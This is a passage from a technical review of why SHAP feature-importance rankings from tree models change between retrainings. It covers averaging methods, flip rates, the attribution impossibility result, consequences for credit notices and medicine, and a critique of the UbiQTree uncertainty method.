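|---|---|---|---|
| Single best | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.613 |
| Large single model | 0.955 | 0.938 | 0.733 |
| Seed averaging | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.576 |
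| DASH | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.591 |

Correlation made rankings from single models less stable, but not rankings from averages across models. Seed averaging did as well as the much more elaborate DASH, which suggests that the benefit comes from averaging separately trained models, no matter how the analyst selects them.

The large single model is weaker evidence for first-mover bias than Caraker and colleagues suggest. It trailed the single best model by 0.020 at a correlation of 0.9, but it already trailed by 0.017 when the features were uncorrelated and none had a near-copy. It also made the least accurate predictions, so overfitting could explain much of its instability.

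The stability scores also depend little on the order within a group. If every group always held the same five places but its members were in random order, two rankings would still have an average correlation of 0.990. Scores below that mean features from different groups are changing places. This can happen when a model divides credit unevenly within groups, because a feature that gets more credit in a weaker group can then outrank one that gets less in a stronger group.

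The top-five lists show this more clearly. At a correlation of 0.9, the average overlap between two runs' lists was about 0.55 for the single best model and 0.43 for the large one, where 1 means the lists match. Averaging raised the overlap to 0.86 with DASH and 0.92 across seeds. The five features in the strongest group belong in those lists, and averaging makes it much more likely that all five appear.

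On real data, the gain depended heavily on how correlated the features were:

| Dataset | Features | Single best | Seed averaging | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductor | 81 | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California Housing | 8 | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

In the breast-cancer data, which describe cell nuclei, 21 pairs of features have an absolute correlation above 0.9, partly because a nucleus's radius, perimeter and area are nearly interchangeable. The stability score of 0.376 is very low, but some of the instability comes from choosing the best of 30 models. When the researchers chose from 200 models, stability fell to 0.339. Evidently many settings predicted about equally well, and which came first was a matter of chance. An ordinary random forest scored 0.922 on the same data, almost as high as DASH, because a forest already averages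 separately trained trees.

All runs on each real dataset used the same rows, so the 0.925 measures agreement between analysts who share a dataset. Rankings computed from new patients' data would probably agree less.

### How much of the variation comes from the data?

Caraker and colleagues separated the two sources of variation with a crossed experiment on simulated data with a correlation of 0.9. They generated seven datasets, used seven model seeds on each, and broke down the variation in importance across the 49 results by source. For the single best model, the choice of model accounted for 40.6% of the variation and the data for 37.6%. The remaining 21.8% came from noise and from seeds having different effects on different datasets.

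With DASH, the model's share fell to 16.2% and the data's share rose to 73.6%. The shares shifted because averaging removed most of the variation from model choice, which fell from 0.636 to 0.089, but less than a third of the variation from the data, which fell from 0.588 to 0.405. An analyst who averages over hundreds of seeds on one dataset can get an almost perfectly repeatable ranking that would still change with another dataset.

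These percentages come from one simulation with strongly correlated features and a search over model settings. They would differ for a model with fixed settings or a much larger dataset.

### When equal credit is wrong

Caraker and colleagues also report that averaging raises the "accuracy" of SHAP rankings, from 0.978 for the single best model to 0.988 for DASH at a correlation of 0.9. They define accuracy as agreement with a ranking that gives every feature in a group the same importance. As they point out, this definition assumes that equal credit is correct. If a model uses feature A and ignores feature B from the same group, an explanation in which only A matters is valid but scores badly. DASH also restricts trees to small random sets of features, which spreads credit by design.

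Equal credit is clearly wrong if only one of two correlated features affects the outcome. In a test of this case with a correlation of 0.9, the feature with no effect received 6.8% of the total importance from the single best model, 7.4% from seed averaging and 8.9% from DASH. At a correlation of 0.95, its share under DASH rose to 17.3%. Its interventional SHAP value is zero for the population target. The average over retrained models is a different target, and averaging more models doesn't bring it any closer to zero.

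### Why no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete

If retrained models disagree about which of two features matters more, a ranking cannot be faithful to every model, stable and complete at once. *The Attribution Impossibility*, by Caraker and colleagues, defines these three properties. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model's attribution for $j$ is larger. It is stable if it is the same for every model, and complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

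By the theorem, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if, for some pair of features $j$ and $k$, $j$ has the larger attribution in one model and $k$ has the larger attribution in another. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say $j$. If the ranking is also stable, it puts $j$ first for both models. But $k$ has the larger attribution in the second model, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

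The proof is correct, and Caraker and colleagues checked it by computer in the proof language Lean. But the result is close to a restatement of the proof's assumption. In an appendix comparing the result with Arrow's theorem on voting, they concede that a fixed ranking trivially cannot match models that rank features differently. The proof does not use correlation, and it works for any two models that order two features differently, whatever the reason.

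According to a separate argument involving correlation, such disagreements must occur when two features have perfectly symmetric roles. This means that swapping them leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, the model class contains the swapped version of every model, and the training algorithm is random and treats both columns the same way. If exact ties also never happen, each feature ranks above the other in half of all training runs.

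Few real features are perfectly symmetric, and some training procedures are not random. As mentioned earlier, XGBoost without random sampling of rows or columns gives the same ranking with every seed. The practical question is therefore how often the order flips, and Caraker and colleagues give a useful approximation:

$$\text{flip rate}\approx\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\Delta|}{\sigma}\right)$$

$\Delta$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation, across models, of the difference between the two features' attributions, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The flip rate is 50% if the features are equally important on average, about 16% if their average attributions differ by one standard deviation, and about 2% if they differ by two.

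They measured flip rates across 50 XGBoost models on the breast-cancer data. The dataset lists both the mean and the "worst" (largest) values of each measurement:

| Pair of features | Correlation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter, worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Mean concavity, mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
| Worst radius, worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
| Mean radius, mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |
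| Mean area, mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |

If a paper ranks worst perimeter above worst area based on one model, that order is little better than chance. But the most correlated pairs don't have the highest flip rates, because the gap in importance between the features also matters. In a dataset of 32,581 loans from Lending Club, a borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, yet their order stayed stable because age was about three times as important.

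The flip rate, which is how often two models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, can be well below 50% even when the features are equally important. It was 48% for features from the same group in one simulation, but only 16% to 19% for single models in another. One possible reason for the lower rates is that models trained on the same dataset learn from the same chance patterns, which favour the same feature every time. Changing only the seed would then understate how arbitrary the order is.

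Caraker and colleagues also trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. In 68% of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features changed order in more than 10% of the models. One such pair near the bottom of the ranking was enough for a dataset to count, so the figure is not the share of datasets in which the most important feature changes, although the paper introduces it that way. Datasets with more features have more pairs that could qualify, which helps explain why the share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

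### Would another value function help?

The SHAP values so far in this section use the interventional value function, which mixes known and background values even if the mixture never occurs in real data. Some researchers prefer a conditional value function, which averages the model's output only over rows that match the known values. In the example with identical columns, $x_1=1$ implies $x_2=1$. Knowing either feature alone therefore raises the expected output from 5 to 10, so each gets a SHAP value of 2.5 at (1,1), whichever column the tree uses.

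With the conditional value function, two models that make the same predictions on realistic data have the same SHAP values. This removes the large swings between (5,0) and (0,5), but two values near 2.5 can still swap ranks after a tiny change in the model. Caraker and colleagues prove that their theorem extends to conditional SHAP when two features have equal effects and symmetric causal roles.

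The drawback is that $x_2$ gets half the credit even though the tree never uses it. Someone who wants to know what information predicts the outcome might accept that, but a developer looking for a bug in the tree would find it misleading.

### Does an averaged explanation describe any model?

Averaging SHAP values over many retrained models has a similar drawback. The two identical columns average about 2.5 each, but none of the trees has those values, so the average arguably doesn't explain any model in use.

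The objection matters most for individual decisions. Caraker and colleagues simulated a lender with five correlated income features and trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on which model the lender consulted. Averaging the attributions gave every applicant one consistent reason. But the researchers recommend averaging only for the explanation and leaving the deployed model unchanged. If that model rejected someone because of their salary, a notice based on the average might wrongly give their bonus as the reason.

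The lender can avoid this by deploying a model that averages the individual models' predictions. Interventional SHAP values are linear in the model, so the averaged model's SHAP values equal the average of the individual models' SHAP values, as long as all are computed with the same background data. For the identical columns, the averaged model is $5x_1+5x_2$, and its SHAP values at (1,1) are exactly 2.5 for each feature. If the SHAP values are in log-odds, the lender has to average the models' log-odds too, since averaging their probabilities would give a different model.

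This equality holds for signed SHAP values. *First-Mover Bias* averages the signed values across models and takes absolute values only afterwards, to rank the features. The code in *The Attribution Impossibility* instead averages each model's mean absolute SHAP value, and the result doesn't generally equal the averaged model's mean absolute SHAP value. Suppose a feature's SHAP value for some row is 2 in half the models and −2 in the other half. The average absolute value is 2, but the feature's SHAP value in the averaged model is zero.

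Deploying an average of several models takes more computation and maintenance than deploying one. In the simulation at a correlation of 0.9, the usual search for a single best model took 43.5 seconds, DASH took 140 and seed averaging took 234. Every later prediction also requires running all the selected models, and someone has to store, test and update them. In return, the averaged explanation describes the deployed model, and averaging lowered the prediction error. This seems worthwhile for small tabular models, but it is harder to justify where predictions must be very fast or a regulator has approved one particular model.

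Even averaging over many models may not settle the order of two features with similar SHAP values. With 25 models, the most even split between the identical columns is 13 to 12, which gives average SHAP values of 2.6 and 2.4 and puts one feature on top by chance. For worst perimeter and worst area, Caraker and colleagues found that averages of ten models still had a flip rate of 45%, and averages of 25 had one of 30%. They report zero for averages of 50, but they had only 50 models in total, so every such average contained the same models and the order could not flip. By their formula, reducing the flip rate to 5% would take about 120 models, so it is more honest to report a tie.

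An analyst who has to keep a single model can report the total SHAP value for a group of nearly identical features. At (1,1), the SHAP values of the two identical columns add up to 5 whichever one the tree uses. The analyst should add the signed values in each row before taking absolute values. In the odd model with SHAP values of 15 and −10, the signed total is still 5, but the absolute values add up to 25.

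## What do readers get wrong when a ranking has no error bars?

A chart sorted by mean absolute SHAP value shows a definite order of features, even if retraining the model would change that order. Without error bars, readers can't tell which positions would stay the same. This matters little to someone who only wants a rough picture of one model, but it leads to mistakes when people act on a feature's exact position or sign. Researchers have documented the instability much better than its consequences, and there seems to be no published case of a patient or borrower shown to have been harmed because a SHAP ranking lacked error bars.

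### Treating a near tie as an order

Suppose two features have mean absolute SHAP values that average 0.30 and 0.27 across retrained models, each with a standard deviation of 0.04. How often a retrained model puts the weaker feature on top depends on the spread of the difference between them:

$$\sigma_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two importances across retrained models, not the correlation between the features in the data. The flip-rate formula from the previous section, here $\Phi(-0.03/\sigma_{\text{diff}})$, then gives the share of retrainings that reverse the order:

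| Correlation between the importances | Standard deviation of the difference | Retrainings that reverse the order |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.069 | 33% |
| 0 | 0.057 | 30% |
| +0.5 | 0.040 | 23% |
| +0.95 | 0.013 | 1% |

In every row of the table, error bars of two standard deviations would run from 0.22 to 0.38 for one feature and from 0.19 to 0.35 for the other. Overlapping bars don't establish a tie, because these bars overlap by the same amount whether the order reverses in a third of retrainings or almost never.

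Bars that don't overlap are more informative. If both features have the same standard deviation, their averages must differ by at least four times that amount. The standard deviation of the difference is at most twice that amount, whatever the correlation, so at most about 2% of retrainings would reverse the order.

The correlation between two features' importances is likely to be negative if the features are near-copies, because credit shifts from one to the other between refits. It can be positive if some retrained models respond more strongly to all their inputs than others do, for example because tuning chose less shrinkage, so that all the importances rise and fall together. An analyst who has stored the results of many refits doesn't need to know the correlation. They can subtract the lower-ranked feature's importance from the higher-ranked feature's within each refit and measure the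 spread of the differences. The share of differences that are negative is the reversal rate, and calculating it this way doesn't require assuming a normal distribution.

These percentages hold if 0.30 and 0.27 are averages over many retrainings. A published chart usually shows one model's values, so the gap of 0.03 is itself noisy. If the two importances vary independently and we know nothing about the gap beforehand, the next run has about a 35% chance of reversing the published order.

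### Dropping a feature that missed the cut

Now suppose those two features are in tenth and eleventh place, and a hospital keeps the top ten for its next model. It drops the eleventh, which would have made the list in roughly a quarter to a third of retrainings. The next model may not suffer, especially if the two features carry nearly the same information. But the hospital would be wrong to conclude that the dropped feature doesn't matter, and perhaps stop measuring it. That is harder to correct than keeping an unneeded feature, because later studies can't analyse data that nobody recorded.

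When many features are similarly important, chance can largely determine which ones make a top-ten list. If 20 features are equally important and their estimates vary independently, each has an even chance of making the list. Two teams' lists would share only five features on average, and the listed features would be no more important than the rest.

In Bensmail's cancer models, the strength of regularisation hardly affected accuracy but changed which genes made the top 50. HMGCS2 usually made the list under strong regularisation and never did under weak regularisation, so a laboratory choosing genes for further work could have included it or left it out, depending on which setting the analyst preferred. But these models were logistic regressions, and nobody followed up the gene lists in the laboratory. For tree ensembles, no study seems to trace a dropped feature to a worse model or a missed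 discovery.

Cutting the list at a wide gap in importance is safer than cutting it at a round number. If there is no wide gap, reporting how often each feature ranks in the top *k* at least lets the reader see which exclusions were close.

### Why the top feature tends to look too important

Suppose ten features each have an average importance of 0.20 across training runs, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.04. In any one run, the top feature ranks first partly because its error happened to be large and positive. The largest of the ten errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the top feature's measured importance averages 0.26. With 50 features, it averages 0.29. In a new run, the feature that ranked first before has an expected importance of 0.20, so a reader comparing the two runs might wrongly conclude that its effect had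 weakened.

This overstatement is sometimes called the winner's curse, and it occurs even when one feature really is more important. In the pair with averages of 0.30 and 0.27, if the two vary independently, the longer bar averages about 0.31. The feature it belongs to has an average importance of about 0.29, because the weaker feature sometimes ranks first. The overstatement of 0.02 is two thirds of the true gap between the features. It shrinks as the gap grows, because a feature that leads by several standard deviations ranks first almost every time.

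The SHAP values are still correct for the model they describe, and the leading feature's importance in that model is exactly 0.26. But that figure overstates how important a reader should expect the feature to be in other models. An analyst can reduce the problem by using some refits to pick the leading feature and others to measure its importance. Using new data is better, because refits on the same dataset all share that dataset's chance patterns.

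### Reporting a "key predictor" that does not replicate

A claim about the world requires an estimate of the population target. *But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2023) observes that researchers who make such claims usually pick a single best-fitting model instead and treat its explanation as representative of the process that generated the data.

Importance estimates can agree across subsamples and still be wrong. One simulation used three features, the first two highly correlated, and an outcome that depended only on the first. The researchers fitted a linear model to each of 100 subsamples and calculated mean absolute Shapley values. The models consistently understated the importance of the first feature. All the subsamples came from one dataset, so they probably shared the same unlucky pattern, and their agreement would have given a reader false reassurance.

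*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) warns about the same habit in business research. It proposes comparing the explanations of many models that predict about equally well. If the explanations differ, many accounts are compatible with the data, and any one model's explanation is less likely to match the true process. Such differences are a reasonable warning sign, but the simulation by Marx and colleagues shows why agreement alone isn't enough to trust an explanation.

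The phrase "key predictor" also appears in medical work. Even Dubey and colleagues, who argue for uncertainty estimates, write that SHAP has identified age and family history as key predictors of breast cancer risk. Doctors knew about both long before SHAP existed, so replication isn't a concern here. But a ranking with two familiar features at the top can make an unfamiliar third one look more credible than it is.

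Expert readers may be especially prone to this. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) asked 22 students and 22 doctors whether they would recommend models after seeing explanations of them. The doctors' trust was associated with whether an explanation agreed with medical knowledge, and the students' trust with whether it was faithful to the model. Agreement with medical knowledge is a sensible check on a model, but it is weak evidence that the less familiar features would keep their ranks after retraining.

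Bensmail's reconstruction of a biomarker study comes closest to a documented failure, since most of the gene panel differed between refits of the model. A stronger case would be a feature that one paper called important because of its SHAP rank but that failed to replicate in a similar study of new patients. No such case seems to have been documented, perhaps because few researchers repeat a SHAP analysis on new data.

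### Reading a sign that is not stable

When an explanation of a single prediction has no error bars, readers can get the sign of a small contribution wrong. Suppose a feature's SHAP value for one patient averages +0.10 across retrained models, with a standard deviation of 0.15. By the normal approximation, the value is negative in about 25% of those models. A reader who sees +0.10 from one model may tell the patient that the feature raises their risk, when another training run could easily have given a negative value. If the feature averaged +0.45 with the same standard deviation, the sign would almost never change.

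*Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021), a study of uncertain explanations, asked people to judge wines with the help of a model that gave each of five chemical properties a positive or negative subscore. For one wine, low vinegar taint had a subscore of −0.1 with an uncertainty of 1.0, so the subscore was almost as likely to be positive as negative. One interviewee, who believed that low vinegar taint should improve a wine, added one point to her estimate of the wine's quality when she saw the interval.

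The interval stopped her from treating −0.1 as a real disadvantage, but she then used the end that suited her. The uncertainty in this study came from noisy measurements of the wine, not from retraining models, and the subscores came from LIME, not SHAP. Still, people could read a SHAP interval that includes zero in the same way. There seems to be no published case of someone acting on the wrong SHAP sign when the sign changes between retrained models.

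### Giving someone the wrong main reason for a decision

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require a lender that rejects an application to state its principal reasons. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. The interpretation doesn't require a fixed number of reasons or any one method of choosing them, but it says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that the statutes and the regulation don't define well what makes a reason "principal".

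These rules concern the model that made the decision, so the fixed-model target applies. In the simulated lender from the previous section, the main reason for a rejection often depended on the choice of model, but every rejected applicant could still have received an accurate notice about the model used to reject them. The official interpretation does not require an error bar.

A lender that ran a sampling-based explainer only once could leave out a principal reason because of noise in the estimates, as the earlier loan example from Hwang and colleagues suggests. TreeSHAP removes the noise that comes from sampling coalitions, which is a good argument for using tree models in lending.

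Even when SHAP values are exact, the lender still has choices to make, including which reference applicant to use as the background data. Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, propose comparing a rejected applicant with an approved one. Suppose income accounts for 2.0 points of the gap to a barely approved applicant and credit history for 1.5. Against a much stronger applicant, the figures might be 2.5 and 4.0, which would change the main reason from income to credit history. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for a reference near the approval threshold, because the notice should tell applicants where they fell short of qualifying. Nair and colleagues instead used a favourable profile in their illustration, at the 75th percentile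 of every predictor.

A ranking can also put near-duplicate features in an order that the data may not support. In one of Nair and colleagues' examples, the number of credit inquiries in the past 12 months ranked above the number in the past 24 months. They noted that this could be reasonable, since recent inquiries may matter more, but could also be an artifact of the high correlation between the two. They combined the two features into a single reason, which avoids ranking one above the other.

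Combining fields can make a reason too vague, though. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) computes exact Shapley values for whole blocks of related fields. It notes that a large value for a revolving-credit block doesn't show whether the applicant had used too much of their credit, owed too much or had too low a limit.

Shanklin and colleagues also describe a case in which using the Shapley formula may produce the wrong reasons. A short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley formula splits the joint effect equally, giving credit history and credit use 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and recent inquiries. But correcting either credit history or credit use would lower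 the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Error bars wouldn't help here because the example has no noise.

In a 2023 circular, the CFPB said that lenders using complex models could not rely on its checklist of sample reasons when those reasons didn't accurately identify why the lender had rejected an applicant. A 2022 circular covered notices for credit decisions based on complex algorithms. The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. According to Shanklin and colleagues, it also withdrew the 2023 circular that year, but the statute and the official interpretation still apply.

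Retraining matters more for what an applicant does next. The notice is meant partly to help people improve a later application, but *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) points out that its advice can become invalid when a new model replaces the old one, even if the notice was accurate.

The European Union's AI Act gives people a broader but less detailed right to an explanation. Under Article 86, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that evaluate creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article doesn't mention the explanation's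 stability or uncertainty, or how to choose between nearly equal reasons.

It is unclear whether rejected borrowers can already use this right. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that a recent amendment postponed the requirements for this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponement in the amended Article 113, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers the rules that classify systems as high-risk but not the chapter containing Article 86. So the right appears to be in force before the rules that determine which systems it covers.

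Neither legal system gives a lender much reason to calculate retraining variability. A lender with two nearly equal reasons can often avoid the problem by stating both. There seems to be no published case of a real borrower receiving the wrong main reason because of an unstable SHAP ranking. The evidence so far comes from simulations, constructed examples and public datasets.

### Do people use the uncertainty when they see it?

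Error bars can prevent these mistakes only if readers take them into account. Some evidence suggests that people are too accepting of explanations without error bars. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) describes a survey in which a large proportion of data scientists trusted explanation tools too much, and warns that researchers tend to take SHAP plots at face value. In a medical user study, *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), participants tended to be more confident in a wrong prediction when the model gave more explanation.

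People may not notice even when an explanation is very poor. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) showed participants a model's age estimates for faces, with image regions highlighted as explanations. Faulty explanations did not significantly reduce participants' trust in the predictions. On a seven-point scale, participants rated sensible explanations 5.37 and random ones 4.71.

By contrast, *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that participants trusted systems without explanations most, and that explanations that misrepresented a moderately accurate system reduced their trust further. But an unstable TreeSHAP ranking describes its own model exactly, so a reader has no mismatch to notice. Borderline decisions may be even harder for readers, since *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) found that people understood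 SHAP explanations significantly less well for cases close to the decision boundary.

The wine study by Wang and colleagues is the most direct test of showing people uncertainty in attributions. Their online experiment analysed responses from 131 people, who judged 15 borderline wines with each version of the system they used. Showing uncertainty in the subscores raised the average time per wine from 15.3 to 18.3 seconds. It did not significantly change participants' trust, their confidence, how helpful they found the system or the quality of their decisions.

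This result supports the argument that readers would ignore error bars on SHAP values. There is also weak evidence that error bars could undermine warranted trust. When the system showed uncertain subscores, the scores given by people with a low tolerance for uncertainty differed from the system's by 3.58 points on average, compared with 2.11 points for more tolerant people. The system was accurate, so moving away from its scores was not an improvement. But this was an exploratory comparison of two kinds of people, and it doesn't show how much the error bars themselves changed anyone's trust.

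The experiment also couldn't detect the main benefit that error bars might have. Error bars should be most useful when an explanation is unreliable and readers ought to rely on it less. The experiment included no such cases because Wang and colleagues deliberately chose ones in which the system performed well.

Studies of uncertainty in predictions, rather than in attributions, are more encouraging. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) asked five medical experts, a very small sample, to assess a model that classified blood cells. Explanations of the model's uncertainty raised the experts' confidence in correct predictions with low uncertainty and lowered it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. The study reports no such improvement for wrong predictions with low uncertainty. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites earlier work in which people made better decisions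 when an estimate came with a confidence interval.

How the uncertainty is presented probably matters too. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) discusses an experiment in which people were better at judging when to trust a model if its confidence was stated in words than if they saw graphs of its features. A note such as "these two features swapped places in 30% of retrained models" may therefore work better than two overlapping error bars, which can't show how often the order reverses. This is a guess, since the experiment didn't test uncertainty about a ranking.

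Hwang and colleagues leave the question of how to communicate unstable explanations to non-experts for future work. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a preregistered experiment on lay users' trust, varied what participants learned about a skin-lesion model's limitations, but not what they learned about the uncertainty of its explanations. A direct test for SHAP would show some readers a ranking with reversal rates and others the same ranking without them, using both stable and unstable rankings. It would measure whether readers who see the rates discard fewer useful features or mistake fewer features for key predictors.

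## Can the uncertainty be estimated without retraining?

Repeating a full analysis hundreds of times can take weeks for a heavily tuned model, and an outside auditor may have the model but not its training data. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get error bars from a single fitted ensemble. UbiQTree uses the disagreement between the trees of a forest, while interval-valued SHAP uses the number of training rows recorded in each leaf. Both are quick, but neither paper tests whether its intervals have the right width.

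### UbiQTree: reweighting the trees of one forest

UbiQTree, which Dubey and colleagues published in the journal *Patterns* in February 2026, treats the trees of a random forest as competing hypotheses. It works as follows:

1. Test each tree on the rows that its own bootstrap sample left out, and turn the accuracies into weights $w_k$ that add up to 1.
2. Draw a random set of weights $\pi_k$ from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative numbers that add up to 1. On average $\pi_k$ equals $w_k$, and a setting called the concentration, $\alpha$, controls how far the draws stray from that average.
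3. Pick trees according to the drawn weights, and average their SHAP values.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and split the variance of the results into parts.

This takes little computation. SHAP values are linear in the model, so TreeSHAP has to run only once per tree, and the software can reuse the results in every draw.

The main test used MIMIC-III, a database of more than 40,000 adults in critical care. Dubey and colleagues trained a forest of 100 trees to sort hospital stays into short (under 3 days), medium (3 to 7 days) and long. The forest got 94.7% of the test cases right. They drew 30 sub-ensembles with a concentration of 0.5. The three leading features were the number of transfers between units, the number of clinical notes, and the number of callouts, which flag a patient as possibly ready to leave intensive care.

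| Class | Feature | Standard deviation of SHAP value | Sign stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Transfers | 0.133 | 79.8% |
| Short | Notes | 0.104 | 77.0% |
| Short | Callouts | 0.065 | 74.5% |
| Medium | Transfers | 0.133 | 73.0% |
| Medium | Callouts | 0.148 | 46.5% |
| Medium | Notes | 0.101 | 51.3% |
| Long | Transfers | 0.139 | 66.0% |
| Long | Notes | 0.126 | 47.8% |
| Long | Callouts | 0.125 | 51.7% |

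Features with larger SHAP values also had larger standard deviations, with a correlation of 0.84 for short stays, 0.89 for medium and 0.69 for long. Dubey and colleagues conclude that the forest's most important features are also its least reliable, and that its explanations for medium stays are too volatile to use for resource planning or early discharge.

The sign stability figures are hard to interpret. The paper defines the measure only as the probability that the sign is constant. If this meant the share of draws with the more common sign, it could not fall below 50% unless some values were exactly zero, but it falls to 46.5% here and to 21.2% on another dataset. The measure may also pool different patients. A high number of callouts could raise the probability of a medium stay for one patient and a low number could reduce it for another, so mixed signs would not necessarily indicate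 uncertainty.

### The variance formula loses the effect of the data

Dubey and colleagues offer an alternative to the law of total variance. With $D$ for the training data and $f$ for the model, their formula is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(\phi\mid D)\bigr]+\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\phi\mid f]\bigr)-\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\phi\mid f],\,\mathbb{E}[\phi\mid D]\bigr)$$

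They call the three terms aleatoric, epistemic and entanglement. A simple case shows that the formula is wrong. Suppose that training involves no randomness, so the data determine the model, and that the SHAP value is 0 for half of all possible datasets and 1 for the other half. Its variance is then 0.25. The formula's first term is zero because nothing varies once we know the data. The second is 0.25, and so is the covariance, because either the model or the data determines the SHAP value. The formula therefore gives $0+0.25-0.25=0$.

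The problem extends beyond this case. Once we fix the row, the value function and the background, the model determines the SHAP value, so the second term is already the whole variance. The covariance equals the part of the variance that comes from the data, so subtracting it removes the effect of the data and leaves twice the seed variance. In the earlier example with two datasets, two seeds and SHAP values of 2, 4, 6 and 8, the true variance is 5, of which seeds contribute 1 and data 4. If the four models are all different, the formula gives $1+5-4=2$.

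The algorithm doesn't calculate this formula anyway. For the entanglement term, the printed pseudocode takes the covariance between each sub-ensemble's mean SHAP value and the variance among its trees. This covariance can't meaningfully be added to or subtracted from a variance because it has different units. If we multiply every SHAP value by 10, variances grow by a factor of 100, but this covariance grows by a factor of 1,000.

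The pseudocode also adds an "interaction adjustment" to each SHAP value, equal to half of the variance among a sub-ensemble's trees. If two trees give −0.4 and +0.4, the average is 0, the variance is 0.16 and the adjusted value is +0.08. The adjustment always raises the value, so it could turn a small negative contribution into a positive one, and the adjusted values no longer add up to the prediction minus the baseline.

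Another part of the paper uses Dempster–Shafer theory, which assigns "belief" to sets of possible values to represent ignorance separately from probability. Dubey and colleagues divide the range of SHAP values into intervals and give every set of intervals a mass equal to the share of trees whose values fall in it. These masses should total 1, but with two intervals they total 2, because each tree counts once for its own interval and once for the pair. If only single intervals receive mass, the total is correct, but the result is an ordinary histogram of the trees' SHAP values.

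### A sub-ensemble of about one and a half trees

A bigger practical problem is the concentration of 0.5. The software spreads this total across 100 trees, and with so little to spread, nearly all the weight in a typical draw lands on one or two of them. The usual measure of how many trees a weighted average effectively contains is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. Using the expected value of that sum, the effective number is

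$$\frac{1+\alpha}{1+\alpha\sum_k w_k^2}$$

With equal tree weights and a concentration of 0.5, this is $1.5/1.005$, or about 1.5 trees. The pseudocode doesn't specify how many trees to pick in each draw, but picking more hardly helps, because even 100 picks would usually include only about three different trees.

If the SHAP values of single trees have a standard deviation of $s$, the weighted averages have a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{1+\alpha}$, which is $0.82s$ here. A forest of 100 trees has a seed noise of $s/\sqrt{100}$, or $0.1s$. The spread that UbiQTree reports is about eight times the forest's seed noise and much closer to the spread of single trees. If the 0.133 for transfers is the spread across draws for a typical patient, retraining the forest with a new seed would change that patient's SHAP value by only about 0.016.

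The analyst's choice of $\alpha$ largely determines the result. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 reduces the spread from $0.82s$ to $0.71s$, and a value of 99 would reduce it to $0.1s$, all for the same forest. The choice also fixes the split between the "epistemic" and "aleatoric" parts. If each tree counts in proportion to its drawn weight, and we leave out the upward adjustment, the average split over many draws is

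$$\underbrace{\frac{s^2}{1+\alpha}}_{\text{between sub-ensembles}}\qquad\underbrace{\frac{\alpha\,s^2}{1+\alpha}}_{\text{within sub-ensembles}}$$

With the setting at 0.5, two thirds of the variance is "epistemic" and one third "aleatoric" for every feature of every patient. This split depends only on the setting the analyst chose, so it can't show whether to collect more data.

Each tree's average weight is $w_k$ at any concentration. A low concentration makes each draw rely on a few trees, which are chosen almost at random if the trees are similarly accurate. Dubey and colleagues instead say that a concentration below 1 focuses the analysis on the most accurate trees.

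These criticisms apply to the printed equations and pseudocode. Dubey and colleagues have released their code, which may sample the trees differently, and that could change the figure of 1.5 trees. The variance formula fails regardless of the code.

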